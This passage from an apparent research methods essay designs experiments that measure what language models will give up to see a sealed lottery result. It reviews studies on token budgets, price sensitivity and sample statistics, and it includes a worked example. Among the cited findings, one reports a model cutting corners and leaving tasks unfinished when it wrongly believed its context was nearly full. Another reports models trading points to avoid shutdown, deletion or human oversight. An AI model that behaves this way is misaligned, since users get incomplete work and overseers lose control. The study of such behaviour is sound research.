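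The situation in the table's top row is common. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), Gemini Flash 2.5 typically used 600 to 850 tokens for reasoning on a search task, whether the researchers allowed it 1,000 or 20,000. If it had 4,000 tokens, losing 500 would make no difference. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, most models' accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand tokens and then began to level off, and some models did worse on some tasks when they reasoned for longer. Spending tokens on a reveal could improve those models' results, so a purchase would not be evidence of curiosity.

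The experimenter should also measure how much accuracy each model loses when it has fewer tokens. The six models in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* used very different amounts when they had practically no limit, from an average of 4,844 tokens for Gemini-3-Flash to 18,099 for Qwen-3.6-Plus. Models that reasoned more concisely tended to lose less accuracy under tight limits. If one model spends 500 tokens on a reveal and another declines, the reason may be that losing those tokens would hurt the second model's accuracy more.

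Measuring a small difference in performance between the two limits takes many runs. With 200 problems under each limit, the standard error of a 4-point difference is about 4.6 points, so the experiment could easily miss it. With 2,000 problems each, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points. Using the same problems under both limits should reduce it further.

### What the model knows about its tokens

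The experimenter has measured how much accuracy the model loses with fewer tokens, but the model may not know this, since it has usually had no practice with these problems at these limits. If it wrongly assumes that 500 tokens make no difference, it may buy the reveal without realising it is giving anything up. The prompt can reduce this problem by truthfully stating the accuracy the experimenter measured under each limit.

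The model must also be told how many tokens it has left. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that can give some Claude models a running count, which covers reasoning, tool calls, tool results and the final answer. In one example with a budget of 100,000 tokens, the model uses 5,000 on reasoning and its first tool call, and the result of that call uses another 2,800.

This feature's budget is only advisory, so the model can exceed it unless the experimenter sets a separate hard limit. The smallest budget it accepts is 20,000 tokens, so the 4,000-token example would need harder problems and a proportionally larger deduction of 2,500 tokens. An ordinary user message also starts a new budget. The experimenter should therefore return the lottery result through a tool call, or a model that buys it may get a new budget along with the answer.

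Some models already behave differently when they appear to be running out of tokens. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that, in the company's programming agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it appeared to be near the end of its *context window*, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. It did this even when plenty of room remained, and it consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. Cognition prevented this behavior by giving the model a window of a million tokens but letting it use only 200,000.

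The 200,000-token limit was real, but the model's estimate of its remaining space seems to have influenced its behaviour more. In a curiosity test, a model that underestimates how many tokens it has left may refuse a reveal even when it has more than enough tokens for it. An experimenter can check for this by asking the model, in separate runs, how many tokens remain.

Internal representations in the same model provide some evidence that a shortage of tokens affects how it processes a task. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) examines representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. As The Transmitter reports, a pattern associated with "desperate" became active when the model recognised that it had used much of its computational budget, and the model then wrote that it needed to be efficient. This suggests that the model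 represents a shortage of tokens as a problem for its task. It doesn't show that the model feels desperate, since the same concept might become active when it reads about somebody else running out of time.

Training may also make a model avoid using tokens for reasons largely unrelated to the task. *The Coupling Tax* mentions Elastic Reasoning, a method that trains a model under a limited token budget. A developer can also reduce a model's reward for long answers. A model trained in either way might refuse a reveal out of habit, even when it has tokens to spare. A model rewarded only for its final answer may instead have learned to use tokens freely. The check with nothing offered in return can help here too. If the model still avoids losing 500 tokens when it has 10,000 more than it needs, its choices reflect more than the effect on its task.

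### Steps and delay

An agent that works in a series of actions can give up some of them to see the lottery result. Suppose that software ends the session after 20 actions, and that seeing the result takes three. The agent then has 17 left for its work, which is a real loss if it needs more than 17 to do the work well. The experimenter can measure this loss as before, by comparing the agent's success rate with 20 actions and with 17.

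A limit on steps fails if the agent can fit more work into each one. Cognition reports that Sonnet 4.5 often runs several commands or reads several files at once, so it could make up for three lost steps by combining others. The experimenter can prevent this by allowing only one command per step. Agents may also have learned to finish quickly because training rewarded them for completing tasks. An agent that refuses extra steps for this reason may be just as curious as one that accepts them, but more inclined to finish.

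A prompt can state a cost in steps without taking away anything the agent needs. This happens if the agent must type a meaningless phrase ten times before seeing the result, but the session has no step limit. People find such work tedious, which is why Goh and colleagues could use a hard squeeze as a cost. Nobody has shown that models find repetition tedious, and whether a model's effort is a sign of motivation is a separate question.

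Delay is harder to use because a model doesn't wait as an animal does. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes a chatbot as alternating between producing text and standing by for the next message. While standing by, it processes nothing, and it can't tell how long the user took to reply. If an experimenter delays a lottery result by an hour, the model receives the same text it would have received after a second, so the delay doesn't affect it.

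Models are also poor at estimating how long their own work takes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested models from four families on 68 tasks and found that they overestimated the time required by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports a similar weakness in conversations. Across 18 models, agents often failed to allow for the time that passed between messages when they decided whether to use a tool again.

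An experimenter who uses delay as a cost should include the current time in every message, because agents have to get the time from an outside source. Agents with a clock tool can often recognise when they need to check it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), agents with such a tool resumed a conversation after a break. They used it in 158 of 210 cases when the user's message left out the date, but in only 30 of 210 when the message included the date.

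A prompt can also state that an outcome will arrive later, but delay doesn't seem to be a reliable cost. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gave GPT-4o choices between $1,000 immediately and other amounts after 1 to 60 months. Its choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly, as it often does for people. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested did not respond consistently to delay when choosing between less money today and more later.

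A model that responds to a stated delay in an orderly way may still be imitating people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an exchange in which a model, explaining how it chose between earlier and later rewards, wrote that it had "simulated a plausible human-like decision pattern" based on behavioural economics. This explanation may not be accurate. But the model would neither receive the money nor wait for it, so its choice could reflect little except what it had learned about people.

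The experimenter can make delay matter to the agent by setting a deadline. For example, software might end the session after ten minutes, and seeing the lottery result might take one minute during which the agent can't work. If the prompt includes a clock, the agent can tell that seeing the result will leave less time for its task. But the amount of work it can do in a minute depends on how busy the computers running it are, so the experimenter can make the loss more consistent by limiting tokens or steps instead.

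A deadline may not influence the agent either. Tagliabue and Dung found that Opus 4 spent a large share of its 20-minute sessions pausing between letters, though it could have used that time to read more of them. It sometimes said that it needed time to take in what it had read. If a model gives up time this readily for nothing in particular, it wouldn't be giving up much by spending a minute on a lottery result.

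Delay could also matter because it keeps a user waiting. Post-training encourages models to be helpful, so a model might decline a reveal that holds up the user's answer. The experimenter would then be comparing the model's interest in the result with its consideration for the user.

### Tool calls and task accuracy

An experimenter can also require the agent to give up tool calls for information. Suppose an agent has five searches to answer a difficult factual question, and seeing the lottery result uses up one of them. The software then refuses a fifth search, and the agent loses whatever that search would have found. Tool calls are convenient for this purpose because they are whole units that are easy to state and count.

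Losing a search may matter very little, however. Xie and colleagues found that models often keep searching after it has stopped helping, so the agent may not need its fifth search. The experimenter should compare accuracy with four and five searches, and choose questions on which the extra search makes a difference. Using up a search on a reveal may also save the agent tokens, because search results can be long. If tokens are limited too, this saving could offset nearly all of the loss. The software can correct for this by deducting the tokens an average search would have used.

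The timing of the offer also matters. Cognition reports that Sonnet 4.5 ran many tools at once early in a session but became more cautious as it approached the end of its context window. The company suspects that the model learned in training to account for the text its tool calls produce. An agent like this might accept an offer to reveal a result early in a session and refuse the same offer near the end, even if it wants the result just as much. The experimenter should make every offer at the same point in the session.

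The most direct sacrifice is some accuracy on the task itself. For example, to see the lottery result, the model might have to give up a page of notes that helps it solve a problem, or accept a harder problem. The experimenter measures the loss in accuracy by running the task with and without the notes, or with each version of the problem.

Deducting marks after the model has answered would not have the same effect. If the prompt says that a reveal lowers the final mark by 10%, but the model's answer is just as good, the marks are only another kind of points. For the cost to be real, a reveal has to make the model less able to do the task.

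Training has probably given models a stronger tendency to protect accuracy than to save tokens or tool calls, since developers reward correct answers directly. Lost accuracy is therefore a promising cost, but it could be too strong. A model that would otherwise choose to see the result may refuse any reveal that makes its answer worse because it is trying to help a user. The experimenter could reduce this risk by making the task practice problems that nobody depends on. But if the prompt suggests that the answers don't matter, the model may stop trying to get them right, and losing accuracy will no longer be much of a cost.

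For a first experiment, a token limit that software enforces and the model can see is probably the best choice. The experimenter can adjust it in small steps, use it with almost any written task, and measure what the model gives up as lost accuracy, without asking it to make its answer worse on purpose. Repeating the experiment with tool calls in place of tokens would still be useful. If a model gives up about the same amount of accuracy for the lottery result in both versions, its choices are less likely to depend on a learned habit about tokens.

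## Checking that the model responds to the price

A model that ignores the price can seem very curious. Suppose it asks to see a lottery result half the time, whatever the price. If an experimenter offers the result only at a price of 4 percentage points of accuracy, the model will buy it in 50% of runs, and the experimenter will record 4 points as its indifference price. But the model would have bought the result just as often at 12 points, so the recorded price doesn't measure how much the model values seeing it.

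This is a practical worry, because many models choose a costly option even when the rules guarantee that it will leave them worse off.

### Asking for help at a guaranteed loss

You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, gave seven models exam-style questions that they could answer themselves or pass to an expert. The models were open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them, and came from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families. The game worked as follows:

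1. The model sees a question with four possible answers, and a fifth option to ask the expert.
2. The prompt states how often the expert is right (60%, 80% or 95%), a fixed fee for asking (0, 0.1 or 0.2 points) and a further cost for waiting (six levels from 0 to 1.5 points).
3. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, whether it comes from the model or the expert. Asking costs the same even if the expert is wrong.

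This gives 54 combinations of accuracy and cost, and each model faced 2,291 questions under all of them. A model that wants points should ask the expert if

its own chance of being right < the expert's accuracy − fee − waiting cost

For example, a model that is 70% sure of its answer should consult a 95% accurate expert if the total cost is 0.1 points, because asking is then worth 0.85 points on average. It should answer by itself if the cost is 0.3. The researchers estimated each model's chance of being right from the probabilities it gave to the four answers when the prompt didn't mention an expert.

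At the highest waiting cost, asking is the worse choice whatever these estimates are, because the model ends up with at most −0.5 points if the expert answers correctly and 0 if it answers wrongly itself. Yet every model asked on at least 20.8% of trials, and one asked on 94.1%.

Raising the waiting cost also often had the wrong effect. When it rose from 0 to 0.1 points, asking should have fallen by 10.1 to 15.6 percentage points, but in four models it rose by 12.0 to 14.4 percentage points. When the cost rose from 0.1 to 1.5 points, only Gemma-4-E4B-it asked noticeably less often, falling from 62% to 56%. Six of the seven models asked more often at the highest waiting cost than when waiting was free.

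These seven may not be typical, because the researchers picked models that asked between 5% and 95% of the time when help was free and the expert was 80% accurate. So they also ran a simpler version, with no fixed fee, on 46 models from nine developers. At the highest cost, 28 of these clearly asked more than 5% of the time, and 16 clearly asked more than half the time. This comparison is rougher, since some models answered only 100 questions at each cost and the response format varied. Still, it suggests that the problem is common but not universal, so an experimenter has to check the model she wants to test.

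### Could these models simply want to know?

Perhaps these models wanted the right answer enough to lose points for it. All seven asked more often when they were less confident, as a curious person might.

A model that wanted to know the answer should prefer a better expert. If it has no idea which of the four options is right, a 60% accurate expert gives it about 0.4 bits of information and a 95% accurate expert gives it about 1.6 bits, assuming the expert's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. When asking was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% changed how often the models asked by only −4.3 to +5.6 percentage points, and four of the seven asked less. Models that cared only about points should have asked 42.0 to 72.4 percentage points more often. So neither a wish to know nor a wish for points explains much of their behaviour. The models could evidently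 read the number, since six of them reported the expert's accuracy correctly every time in a separate task.

Curiosity also doesn't explain why a small cost made four models ask more often, since the answer is no more interesting when it costs a tenth of a point. The prompt had already stated how good the expert was, so the models didn't need to judge quality by price, the way people sometimes do.

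A more serious objection is that the points were only a stated cost, so losing them may not have affected the models' choices. If so, however, the rate of asking should have stayed level as the cost rose. You and colleagues also tried adding a reminder to maximise the expected score. With the reminder, Gemma-4-E4B-it's rate of asking still rose by 12.0 percentage points at the first small cost, then fell by 9.8 as the cost rose to its maximum. The reminder may have helped, but it didn't make the model respond sensibly to price.

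The model can use the expert's answer, because it replaces the model's own. This experiment therefore would not have measured curiosity even if every model had handled the costs perfectly. It is relevant because it shows how often a model may buy something at a loss for reasons other than curiosity.

### The same cost in different words

In one version of the game, models lost no points for asking the expert. Telling them that the expert would reply after 0 seconds made five of the seven models ask more often, by 0.7 to 23.0 percentage points. A zero-second wait doesn't change the offer, but mentioning it may draw attention to the expert or make the service sound prompt.

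In another version, eight models answered trivia questions and could call a larger model as the expert. The prompt described the delay as the state of a server, and each second cost 0.01 points. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini went from asking on 68.6% of questions to 29.7% as the delay grew to 20 seconds, but it asked on 70.8% at 150 seconds, when asking cost 1.5 points. An experimenter who had stopped at 20 seconds would have concluded that the model was sensitive to price.

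The study by You and colleagues also tested the reverse, deducting points when the model answered by itself rather than when it asked for help. A model that takes deductions into account should then ask for help more often as the deduction grows. Six of the seven models responded less than they should have. The trivia experiment included a similar test, in which answering alone used up battery power. As the deduction rose from 0.1 to 1.5 points, Qwen3-14B should have increased its requests by 71.4 percentage points, but they fell by 0.2.

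The option labels may also have affected how often the models asked the expert. The expert was always option 5 in the main experiment, so a model biased toward the last option would have asked more often. In a follow-up, the researchers rotated the labels and tested three of the models on school science questions. At the highest waiting cost, with an 80% accurate expert, Qwen3-4B still asked on 58.3% of questions, but Gemma-4-E4B-it asked on only 12.3%, down from 56.0% in the main experiment. We can't attribute this drop to the labels alone, because the questions also changed and may have been easier.

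### Knowing the numbers and using them

To find out where the models went wrong, You et al. removed the questions and left only the arithmetic. The prompt gave the model's own chance of being right, the expert's accuracy and the cost, and asked for the action with the higher expected score. All seven models identified the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. Yet they picked the better action on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, where always giving the same response would have scored 50%. When the prompt also supplied both expected scores, they were right on 83.4% to 99.7% of trials. So the models could compare two values, but often failed to combine the accuracy and the cost into a value they could compare.

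Printing the result of this calculation in the prompt would spare the model from doing it, but can also make the model worse at answering the questions. When the researchers added a table of expected scores to real science questions, the accuracy of the three models they tested fell by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points under the original wording. Unrelated text of the same length lowered accuracy much less.

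In the design where a model gives up tokens to see a lottery result, the prompt states the model's measured accuracy under each token limit. That statement may itself lower the model's accuracy, so the experimenter should include it when she measures accuracy under each limit. Otherwise, she may misjudge how much accuracy the model gives up to see the result.

The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning in the main experiments and read each choice from the probabilities of the first token, so the models could not work out the costs in writing. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) found that written reasoning can matter a great deal. They had models make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then either act on the prediction or pass the case to a human. In one condition, they told the models in the prompt that acting on a wrong prediction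 cost four times as much as passing the case on, so a model should act only if its chance of being right was above 75%.

| | Correct choices, Qwen3.5-9B | Correct choices, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stated costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason about them. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, but the gain from combining stated costs with reasoning was large. A curiosity test should therefore let the model reason before it chooses. Even then, Qwen3.5-9B chose wrongly about one time in five and GPT-5-mini about one time in eight, so the test still needs to check that the model responds to the price.

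If the price is in tokens, a model that reasons at length before declining the offer would use up tokens anyway. The software should not count the tokens spent on this decision toward the limit, so that the model pays only if it buys.

### When a model misses a small difference

Some models respond to prices but overlook small differences. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), models shopped for a customer in a mock online store. In one test, the eight products on the page were identical except that one was cheaper, so buying any of the others was a dominated choice. When the discount was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper product more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. Both missed it much less often when the discount was 10%.

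Unlike the models that kept asking the expert whatever the price, these models chose better when the price difference was larger. An experimenter running a curiosity test could therefore change the price in large steps, since a model that can't distinguish a charge of 500 tokens from one of 505 may still distinguish 500 from 1,000.

The position of a product on the page also affected the models' choices. With everything else equal, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones. Telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference, so the experimenter has to vary the order of the options. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so the experimenter should also repeat the checks whenever a developer updates a model.

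### When a response to price is coherent

A model should also respond to the price in an orderly way. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested this with the points game that Keeling and colleagues had used for pain and pleasure. Picking 3 still earned the most points, but in each of five scenarios it also brought one consequence: reduced computing power, lost capabilities, a shutdown, human oversight or a chance of deletion. In a sixth scenario, picking 2 brought free time. The researchers tested eight models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, for 48 combinations of model and scenario. They varied the stated intensity of each consequence from 0 to 10 and ran every level 50 times.

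For each combination they estimated a *switch point*, the intensity at which the model picks 3 half the time. This is the counterpart of an indifference price. They fitted a curve of the form

log-odds of picking 3 = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × intensity

which gives a switch point of −*b*₀/*b*₁. For GPT-4o and deletion, *b*₁ was −0.95 and the switch point was 3.89. According to this curve, GPT-4o picks 3 about 98% of the time when there is no chance of deletion and about 12% of the time at intensity 6.

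Intensity 0 served as a control, because the prompt explained that 0 meant no shutdown, no oversight and so on. A model that understands this has no reason to avoid 3. But GPT-4o's switch point for shutdown was −5.56, with a *b*₁ of −0.40, so the fitted curve predicts that it would pick 3 only about 10% of the time at intensity 0. It seems to have reacted more to the mention of a shutdown than to its length. The effect of intensity on its choices was still statistically significant, so a significant trend doesn't show that a model has understood the price.

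Of the 48 combinations, 23 had a significant trend. Of those 23, 16 had a switch point between 0 and 10 according to the paper's table, or 15 according to its text. Mikaelson and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, also considering the size of the change and whether it went steadily in one direction.

| Response to rising intensity | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Large and gradual change | 1 |
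| Sharp switch at some level | 4 |
| Significant but weak or irregular change | 17 |
| No trade-off | 26 |

The first two groups make 5 coherent combinations, or 10.4%. (The paper's introduction gives 8.3%, and one passage mentions only two sharp switches, but the full table supports five.)

This standard is probably too strict. A combination counted as coherent only if the share of 3s never moved the wrong way from one level to the next. With 50 runs per level, the standard error of that share is up to 7 percentage points, so a model with a steady tendency could easily fail by chance. GPT-4o's response to deletion went from always picking 3 to never picking it, yet it still fell in the third group. The last group also includes models that picked 3 nearly every time, which may only mean that they followed the prompt's instruction to maximise points.

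The one gradual case, however, is doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded gradually to losing capabilities, but the prompt for that scenario mistakenly defined the scale in terms of shutdown time, so we can't tell which of the two consequences the model was responding to.

Adding a single sentence saying that this was the final round of the game also lowered GPT-4o's switch point for human oversight from 7.34 to 3.82, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's switch points mostly changed little. These figures are rough because this version had only 10 runs per level, but an indifference price measured with a single wording might not mean much.

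An orderly response to price doesn't rule out imitation either. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found in *Mimicry Without Understanding* that GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 copied a stated human preference less as copying it became more costly.

### Whether the model takes in what it buys

A model might respond perfectly to the price and still ignore the information. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* left complete solutions where agents would find them and examined why the agents often didn't use them. A second model read the agents' reasoning after each solution they had seen but not used. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and at most 4.9% in which an agent preferred to solve the task its own way. On one set of programming tasks, the reasoning didn't mention the solution at all in more than 96% of these cases. So the belief that using a solution would be cheating doesn't explain why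 most of the agents left the solutions unused.

The agents could use the solutions when someone drew attention to them. On a set of command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b normally opened or ran the solution file in 37% of runs. This rose to 53% with a message prompting it to consider whether anything it had seen might be relevant, and to 95% with instructions to run the file. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high also increased use of the file, from 18% to 46% of the runs in which the agent came across it.

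(The paper calls what the agents lacked "environmental curiosity", but this too is an interest in information that helps with a task.)

If a model buys a lottery result and its later reasoning never mentions whether the ticket won, the purchase may reflect a tendency to accept offers or use tools more than curiosity about the result. The experimenter can read the reasoning and the closing message for signs that the model registered the result. Asking the model whether the ticket won is less informative, because it can look back at the result in its context.

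A stricter check is to offer the same result again at the same price immediately after the model has bought it. A model that has taken in the answer has nothing left to learn, so it should decline. These repeat offers belong in separate runs because they could make the model doubt what it has been told.

### The checks to run first

The checks in the table assume that a model can spend 500 of its 4,000 tokens to see the result of a locked bet. The experimenter should run them before looking at how curious the model seems, and decide in advance what counts as passing. She might require the model to choose a pure loss in fewer than 5% of runs. A hundred runs would be a reasonable minimum, because even a model that never fails in 100 runs could have a true failure rate of about 3%.

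| Check | What a model that responds to the price should do | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero price:** offer the result free, both with the words "costs 0 tokens" and with no mention of cost | Accept equally often with both wordings, and at least as often as at any higher price | The mention of a cost affects the choice, whatever its size |
| **Dominated choice:** offer to take away 500 tokens and give nothing in return | Decline almost every time | The model doesn't mind the loss or hasn't understood it, so its purchases don't show what it would give up for information |
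| **Rising prices:** increase the charge in large steps until paying would ruin the model's work | Buy less often as the price rises, and almost never at the top | If purchases stay level, the price isn't working as a cost. If they fall and then rise again, no single indifference price describes the model |
| **Swapped labels:** change the order and names of the options | Buy about as often as before | The model favours a position or a label |
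| **Reworded cost:** say "you will have 3,500 tokens left" instead of "this costs 500 tokens" | Buy about as often as before | The model is reacting to a phrase, and the measured price holds only for that wording |
| **Moved cost:** charge 500 tokens for declining and nothing for seeing the result | Choose to see the result almost every time | The model ignores the cost or is drawn to whichever option mentions one. It may also be avoiding the result |
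| **Repeated offer:** sell the same result a second time | Decline | The model hasn't taken in what it bought, or it accepts whatever the prompt offers |

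## A worked experiment from prompt to price estimate

An experimenter can combine a sealed lottery, a price and an uninformative control in one test of a single model. All results in the example below are invented.

### The offer

The test adapts the lottery that Bennett and colleagues gave to people. A run goes as follows:

1. Before the session, software draws the result of a ticket worth 40 points and stores it.
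2. The model reads about the ticket and may turn over a card for 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points.
3. If it accepts, the software shows it the card.
4. The model solves a maths problem worth 100 points, then writes a short closing message that nobody scores.

The prompt for one run might read:

> Ticket 4471 had a 50% chance of winning 40 points. The draw took place before this session, and nothing can change the result. If the ticket won, the points go into your final total automatically. You will solve a maths problem worth 100 points. The ticket has nothing to do with the problem. No later question will ask about the ticket, and the system keeps no notes after the session. Before you start the problem, you may turn over a card that shows whether ticket 4471 won. This takes 4 points off your final total, whether the ticket won or lost. Software picked the price at random. If you leave the card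 face down, you will not see it later. Reply A to turn over the card, or B to go straight to the problem.

The card costs the same whether the ticket won or lost, so buying it is a dominated choice. Bennett and colleagues charged for the information only when the ticket won, but that wouldn't work here because the experimenter also varies the odds. Under that rule, an 8-point card would cost 0.8 points on average if the ticket had a 10% chance of winning, and 8 points if it was certain to win.

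A model may draw conclusions from the price, so the prompt states that software picked it. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, gives the example of a product that costs $8 instead of $5. A model may assume that competitors' prices and the whole market have changed too. In this test, it might assume that a card costing 16 points must be worth reading.

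A model that declines never learns the result. The experimenter could instead offer to reveal it early, as in the human experiments, but a model doesn't experience the wait. The software also shouldn't show the model its total during the session, since the total could reveal whether the ticket had won.

The prompt for the uninformative control offers "a card that repeats ticket 4471's chance of winning", which gives the model nothing to find out, and is otherwise the same. Bennett and colleagues used randomly coloured cards for their control. The closest equivalent here would be a card with "won" or "lost" printed on it at random, but a model might be curious about which word it shows.

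The experimenter runs both cards at all six prices, for tickets with a 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% chance of winning. This gives 2 × 6 × 4 = 48 combinations. Each run starts a new session, and the experimenter swaps the labels A and B in half of the runs.

### Charging tokens instead of points

The loss of points is only stated, so the experimenter repeats the whole experiment with a real loss. The model now gets 4,000 tokens for the maths problem and loses 125 of them for each unit of the price. Before running this version, the experimenter measures how often the model solves similar problems under each token limit.

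| Price | Tokens left | Problems solved | Average loss on a 100-point problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 72% | None |
| 1 | 3,875 | 71% | 1 point |
| 2 | 3,750 | 70% | 2 points |
| 4 | 3,500 | 68% | 4 points |
| 8 | 3,000 | 63% | 9 points |
| 16 | 2,000 | 50% | 22 points |

Because the problem is worth 100 points, losing 4 percentage points of accuracy lowers the model's score by 4 points on average. The experimenter can therefore compare the two versions in the same units. At the higher prices, the loss in accuracy is larger than the nominal price, so the analysis should use the last column.

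In the prompt, the sentence about losing points becomes "This leaves you 3,500 of your 4,000 tokens for the problem", followed by the model's measured accuracy under both limits. Software enforces the limit, and the tokens the model uses to decide about the card don't count towards it.

### From buying rates to a price

For each card, the experimenter fits a curve of the form

log-odds of buying = constant − slope × price

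The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of buying divided by the chance of not buying. They equal zero at the indifference price, where the chance of buying is 50%, so that price is the constant divided by the slope.

Suppose that the ticket has an even chance of winning and the model pays in points. The informative card has a constant of 1.2 and a slope of 0.3. The control has a constant of 0.6 and the same slope. Then:

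indifference price of the informative card = 1.2 ÷ 0.3 = 4 points

indifference price of the control = 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 points

payment for the information itself = 4 − 2 = 2 points

Without the control, the experimenter would have reported 4 points, twice what the model pays for the result itself. The fitted curves give these buying rates:

| Price in points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
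| Informative card | 77% | 71% | 65% | 50% | 23% | 3% |
| Control | 65% | 57% | 50% | 35% | 14% | 1% |

At a price of 4 points, the model buys the informative card 50% of the time and the control about 35% of the time. With 200 independent trials of each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 200 + 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. The difference of about 15 points is therefore about three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance if the model treated the cards alike. Using all six prices is better still. With 200 independent trials for each card at each price, the standard error of the 2-point estimate is about 0.33 points, so the estimate is about six standard errors from zero.

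Suppose the version with tokens gives constants of 0.5 and 0.1 and a slope of 0.2. The indifference prices are then 2.5 and 0.5 points, which again differ by 2. The model buys both cards less readily when it pays in tokens, but gives up about as much for the information as before. If the difference had disappeared, the experimenter would have reason to doubt that the stated points were working as a cost.

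Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024) used much the same method in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* to estimate how much people would pay to learn a gamble's outcome in advance. They gave 565 people choices between a gamble that revealed its outcome in advance and one that didn't, and varied the difference in average winnings. People were indifferent between the two when the informative gamble paid 1.00 cent less on average, with a standard error of 0.19 cents.

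The calculation can go wrong if the slope is close to zero, because dividing by a tiny number gives a huge price. In Mikaelson and colleagues' points game, GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices hardly changed with the amount of human oversight, and the fitted slope was 0.03. The formula put the model's switch point at 68.83 on a scale that stopped at 10. The experimenter should report an indifference price only if the slope is clearly negative and the price falls within the range she tested.

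If a model's response is very sharp, the experiment gives only a range for its indifference price. When a model always buys at 4 points and never at 8, many steep curves fit equally well, and that price could be anywhere between 4 and 8. Claude Opus 4.1 switched this abruptly when Mikaelson and colleagues varied its chance of deletion, and its reported switch point of 0.50 is just the midpoint of the two lowest levels they tested. An experimenter who sees such a switch can test more prices between those on either side of it.

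In a study by You and colleagues, some models asked for help more often once it had a small cost. A curve that can only fall as the price rises would hide such an increase, so the experimenter should compare the curve with the actual buying rate at each price, then refit it without the free offers. Bennett and colleagues made a similar check on their human data, and their conclusion held.

If the slopes for the two cards clearly differ, the gap between the curves depends on the price, which a single difference would not show. The experimenter should then show both curves alongside the two indifference prices.

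### Why 200 samples are not always 200 trials

The simplest way to get 200 trials is to send the same prompt 200 times. Mikaelson and colleagues sent one prompt 50 times at each intensity and treated the answers as separate observations.

Suppose the words "face down" make this model more likely to buy. All 200 samples share the effect, and sending the prompt another thousand times won't remove it. The experimenter learns precisely how the model responds to that prompt, but she wants to know how it responds to this kind of offer. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that answers from fresh sessions may be independent draws from one model's possible outputs, but they aren't independent in the way that answers from different people are.

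Survey researchers measure this loss of information with the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

design effect = 1 + correlation × (average samples per prompt − 1)

The correlation measures how much more alike two answers to the same prompt are than answers to different prompts. Dividing the number of samples by the design effect gives the number of independent trials they are worth. With a correlation of 0.3, the 200 samples at a price of 4 points would be worth the following:

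| Different prompts | Samples of each | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials | Difference between the cards, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 60.7 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.7 | 54 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 4 | 1.9 | 105 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 3.0 |

Ignoring the repetition would give three standard errors in every row. The effect can be just as serious in real data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed the scores of Anthropic models on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error.

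The experimenter therefore needs many prompts that differ in more than the ticket number. She could write 50 wordings of the offer, each about a raffle, a prize draw at a school fair or a sealed auction lot, and use each with four different combinations of prize and maths problem, making 200 items. *GYROval* cites about 50 independent groups as a standard minimum for this kind of analysis, though Lin warns that no single number is safe for every design.

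Each item should appear once in each of the 48 combinations, for 9,600 runs in points and another 9,600 in tokens. The experimenter can then compare the two cards within each item. If a wording makes the model more likely to buy both cards, most of that effect cancels out. With the same correlation of 0.3, and wordings that affect both cards equally, the difference at 4 points would rise from 3.0 to about 3.6 standard errors. But the effect of a wording that makes only one card more attractive would not cancel out, so she still needs many wordings.

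To estimate the uncertainty without assuming that the 200 items are independent, the experimenter can use a *bootstrap*. She draws 50 wordings at random from her 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs for each one. She then refits the curves and records the payment for information. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of these payments shows how much the estimate depends on which wordings she wrote. You and colleagues did the same with exam questions, using 2,000 repetitions and keeping each question's results under all costs together.

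The simple standard-error formula is also unreliable with little data. At a price of 16 points, the experimenter expects only about five purchases of the informative card in 200 runs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points, and favours a Bayesian model that accounts for how the questions are grouped.

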